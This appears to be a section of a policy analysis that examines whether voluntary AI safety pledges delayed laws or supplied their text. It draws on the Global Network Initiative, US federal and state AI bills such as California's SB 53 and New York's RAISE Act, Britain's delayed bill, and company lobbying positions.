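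Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company nonetheless played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would adopt its other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry adopted them too.

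Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Such commitments would make a long pause hard to afford, and the July policy no longer includes Anthropic's 2023 promise to plan its finances for one. He also reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The old policy would have required some of its strictest safeguards for a similar ability, or a pause until they were ready.

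## Legislative record: have technology pledges delayed law or supplied its text?

### The Global Network Initiative

In February 2006, members of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their business in China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped convict a journalist, Shi Tao, who was serving a ten-year sentence. The day after the hearing, Representative Chris Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act. It would have barred American internet companies from storing users' personal data in countries that restrict the internet, and required them to report what they censored there.

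Google, Microsoft and Yahoo began talks with human rights groups, academics and investors, and in October 2008 they launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Members promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship, and to let independent assessors review how they do it.

The companies organised after Congress threatened them, and Smith's bill never became law. Both facts fit the explanation that companies make pledges to forestall legislation. But the bill was in trouble before the GNI existed. A House committee approved it in October 2007, and the full House never voted on it. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, died in February 2008.

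The GNI did not end the demand for a law either. Senator Richard Durbin urged other technology companies to join, but most did not. In March 2010 he announced that he would introduce a bill to make internet companies liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to protect human rights. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that a pledge covering only part of an industry, as the GNI did, would not end that demand.

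Smith kept reintroducing his bill. The 2011 version relied mainly on disclosure and offered a safe harbour to companies that belonged to the GNI or a similar body. A pledge that companies had written under the threat of a strict law had become part of a milder bill, which Congress did not pass.

### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, technology leaders lobbied against a voluntary scheme, at least partly because it might become compulsory. President Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let AI companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. He postponed it indefinitely while some of the invited executives were on their way to the ceremony (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him to object, as had Elon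 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme.

Sacks reportedly feared that the tests would amount to licensing and that a later administration could easily make them mandatory. The preparation explanation relies on the same path from pledge to law, but here that path gave opponents of the law a reason to stop the pledge. Kahn reports these reasons only for Sacks, who is an investor, so Musk and Zuckerberg may have had other reasons. Musk's company xAI agreed that spring to let a government centre test its models before release, so Musk was probably not against all such testing.

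No pledge delayed a law in this case, because the order would not have bound anyone. The lobbying delayed the order only briefly. Trump issued an order in June that set up a voluntary scheme for early access to models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

### The Senate and the September accord

The threat of a federal law rose and then fell in the weeks before six companies signed the White House accord. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, on 10 September, senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

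By 16 September, the chance to legislate before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). At about the same time, the Senate blocked a separate proposal by the Republican John Kennedy (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Early on 29 September, the two senators leading the bipartisan talks, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, said in an interview that they had reached a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

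The companies signed the accord later that day, and Zuckerberg reportedly had the idea for it only the week before. The accord therefore cannot have caused the bipartisan bill to stall.

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, and the bill failed. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

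Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. None of these reasons depends on the accord, and Cruz and the Trump administration had been using the last two for about two years. The vote is also weak evidence of how many senators wanted the bill, because one objection was enough to block it. Warner promised to keep pushing but expected Congress to be away until after the elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

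The accord may still have helped keep a law off the agenda. When reporters asked about regulation that day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. This is the clearest example of a politician using the accord in place of a law. But Johnson might have declined anyway. The president opposed regulation, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Another Republican, Senator Thom Tillis, drew the opposite lesson from the same meeting, suggesting that legislators find out which self-imposed rules the industry could work under and perhaps build a certification scheme from them.

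### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has delayed a law meant to follow a voluntary pledge. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make AI companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. No bill followed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had held back the legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

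A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. That autumn, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to seek agreement on them during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so a national bill could be a long way off. Governments, not companies, would be agreeing these principles, so the delay is poor evidence that companies can postpone a law by making promises. But it does show that a government can announce plans to turn a pledge into law and then change its mind for diplomatic reasons.

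### What California's law took from earlier pledges

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best evidence that pledges can supply the text of a law. The state legislature wrote in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. This is close to the cycle Wildeford described, in which legislators turn an industry practice into law because some companies fall short of it.

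New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments replaced much of its text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | Earlier pledge | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
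| Safety framework | Seoul, 2024: publish one with thresholds for intolerable risk, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Publish one that explains the company's thresholds and safeguards, and comply with it |
| Model weights | White House, 2023: invest in security to protect unreleased weights | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights |
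| Reports on new models | White House, 2023: publish reports that cover abilities, limits and safety tests | Publish a report by the time of release, with a summary of risk assessments |
| Safety incidents | No deadline for telling the government | Tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The first three duties closely follow the pledges and even reuse the word "unreleased". Leading developers were already publishing "system cards", which SB 53 accepts as reports on new models. The law adds legal force by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks and barring materially false statements about them. It also goes further than the pledges on incidents. New York kept a shorter general deadline of 72 hours for reporting them.

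SB 53 is weaker than the Seoul pledge in one respect, because it does not include the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A developer sets its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, without breaking this rule.

Legislators had tried to write such a limit into law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban, but the final version lacks it. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell, from $10 million to $1 million.

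CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act amid industry opposition, but Illinois kept them in SB 315. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

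Both ideas later appeared in voluntary pledges. The White House accord of September 2026 includes independent auditors, and the Paris Call of that November includes shutdown mechanisms. Companies may have been willing to promise what they would not accept as a legal duty, as advocates of soft law would expect. But the companies that opposed the bills were not exactly the same ones that signed the pledges, and several serious incidents in 2026 may have changed companies' minds.

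### Where companies stood on the bills

Companies' letters and submissions, along with press reports, show how four signatories of the Seoul commitments responded to California's two bills and to the idea of overriding state laws.

| Company | SB 1047 (strict) | SB 53 (mild) | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws, but would let a federal transparency standard replace them |
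| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the state to accept certain federal or European commitments as compliance | Asked for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed it | A trade association it belongs to opposed it | Supported it |
| Meta | Opposed it | A trade association it belongs to opposed it; Meta called the signed law a positive step | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |

Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI, which had recently signed the Seoul commitments, had much less to lose than its established rivals.

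OpenAI has twice proposed that voluntary commitments take the place of state laws it had not helped to write. In March 2025, it proposed to the White House that AI companies get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That August, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both proposals would have forestalled state regulation, though OpenAI was also asking for national rules.

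Anthropic comes closest to being a company that signs pledges to prepare for law. It backed SB 53, a mild bill, after a stricter one had failed, whereas a firm trying to avoid regulation should have opposed both. But Anthropic risked little by endorsing the bill in September 2025, because the Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The bill's sponsors argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", so it would mainly burden developers that did less than Anthropic. The company may also have feared that New York would pass something stricter, because Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act.

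The industry split less clearly over New York's RAISE Act. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that legislators scaled the bill back after pressure from technology companies. After Hochul signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law and called for a federal one. But a company's public statements about a bill can differ from how its leaders spend money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026.

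Companies' support for federal legislation should be interpreted with particular caution. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points out that companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that they are unlikely to pass, and later claim to have warned everyone. On 15 September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry leaders asking for rules that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to write. Companies risk little by asking for a law at such a time. Endorsing a particular bill that has a good chance of passing is much better evidence that a company supports regulation.

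The states' laws also changed companies' reasons for supporting or opposing a federal bill. In June 2026, two members of the House, one from each party, published a draft bill that would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company that disliked a federal duty to publish frameworks in 2024 has less reason to object now that California requires them, and it might gain from a single set of rules. It may still dislike the draft's audits and its penalties of up to $1 million a day.

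Disagreement in Congress over whether to override state laws has probably delayed federal legislation more than any pledge has. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes that defeat to opposition among Republicans. In September 2026, Cruz still wanted any bill to address state laws, so a dispute that companies had helped to start was holding up even bills that some of them supported.

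### Borrowing, lobbying or a common source

Similar wording in a law and a pledge does not prove that legislators copied the pledge. CSIS attributes the resemblance to "coevolution", meaning that the same small group of people and companies worked on all the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. That report recommended much of what SB 53 contains, so some of the text may have reached the law through academics rather than companies.

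Part of SB 53's text clearly came from government. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that President Biden's executive order introduced in 2023. The commitments companies made that July contained no such threshold.

Lobbying could produce the same resemblance. Anthropic published a proposed transparency law in July 2025, while California and New York were debating their bills, and openly meant it to influence them. If legislators used it, they were following a company's idea of what the law should be, rather than learning that an existing promise had worked. But the proposal cannot explain every similarity. CSIS notes with surprise that it contained no security measures, while SB 53 covers the protection of model weights in terms close to the earlier pledges.

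The amendments help show whether legislators were learning from pledges or responding to lobbying. If they had mainly learned from pledges, they should have kept the duties that companies had shown to be practical. Leading developers had used outside testers since 2023, yet California's legislators removed compulsory audits and asked companies only to describe how they used outside testers. A full audit is more demanding than the testing companies had promised, so legislators may have had their own doubts about it. But industry opposition more simply explains why legislators dropped audits and kept the duty to publish frameworks.

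### From a strict law to a mild one

A pledge could make legislation more likely but strict legislation less likely. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 10 and be worth 10 to the public, while a mild law would cost it 2 and be worth 5. The pledge gives legislators a ready-made text for the mild law.

| | Chance of strict law | Chance of mild law | Chance of no law | Expected cost to the company | Expected value to the public |
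|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pledge | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| With a pledge | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The company gains even though a law of some kind has become more likely. The pledge has both prepared the way for a law and prevented the strict bill, so someone who looked at only one of these effects would miss the other.

The result changes if the strict law was always unlikely. If it had a 10 per cent chance with or without the pledge, and the pledge still raised the chance of a mild law from 20 to 50 per cent, the company's expected cost would rise from 1.4 to 2.0. A company worried only about the cost of regulation would therefore not sign. The public would gain from the pledge, because the expected value of legislation would rise from 2.0 to 3.5.

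California in 2024 was more like the first case, because SB 1047 had passed both houses and needed only the governor's signature. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a milder law based on company practice replaced it. But the evidence that pledges caused the strict bill to fail is thin. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", and he did not cite companies' promises as a reason for the veto. A year later he signed a law that placed most of its duties on an even smaller group of developers, so his stated reason is hard to accept as the whole explanation. Company lobbying against SB 1047 is a more obvious influence on him than the pledges those companies had signed.

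The pledges probably mattered more to the bill that followed. After the strict bill failed, legislators who still wanted a law could choose duties that leading developers had already accepted in public, which made it harder for those companies to call the new bill impossible. The forestalling and preparation explanations both allow for this outcome, and the companies need not have planned it. No strict bill has come as close to passing in Congress, so it is harder to argue that the pledges have spared companies a strict federal law.
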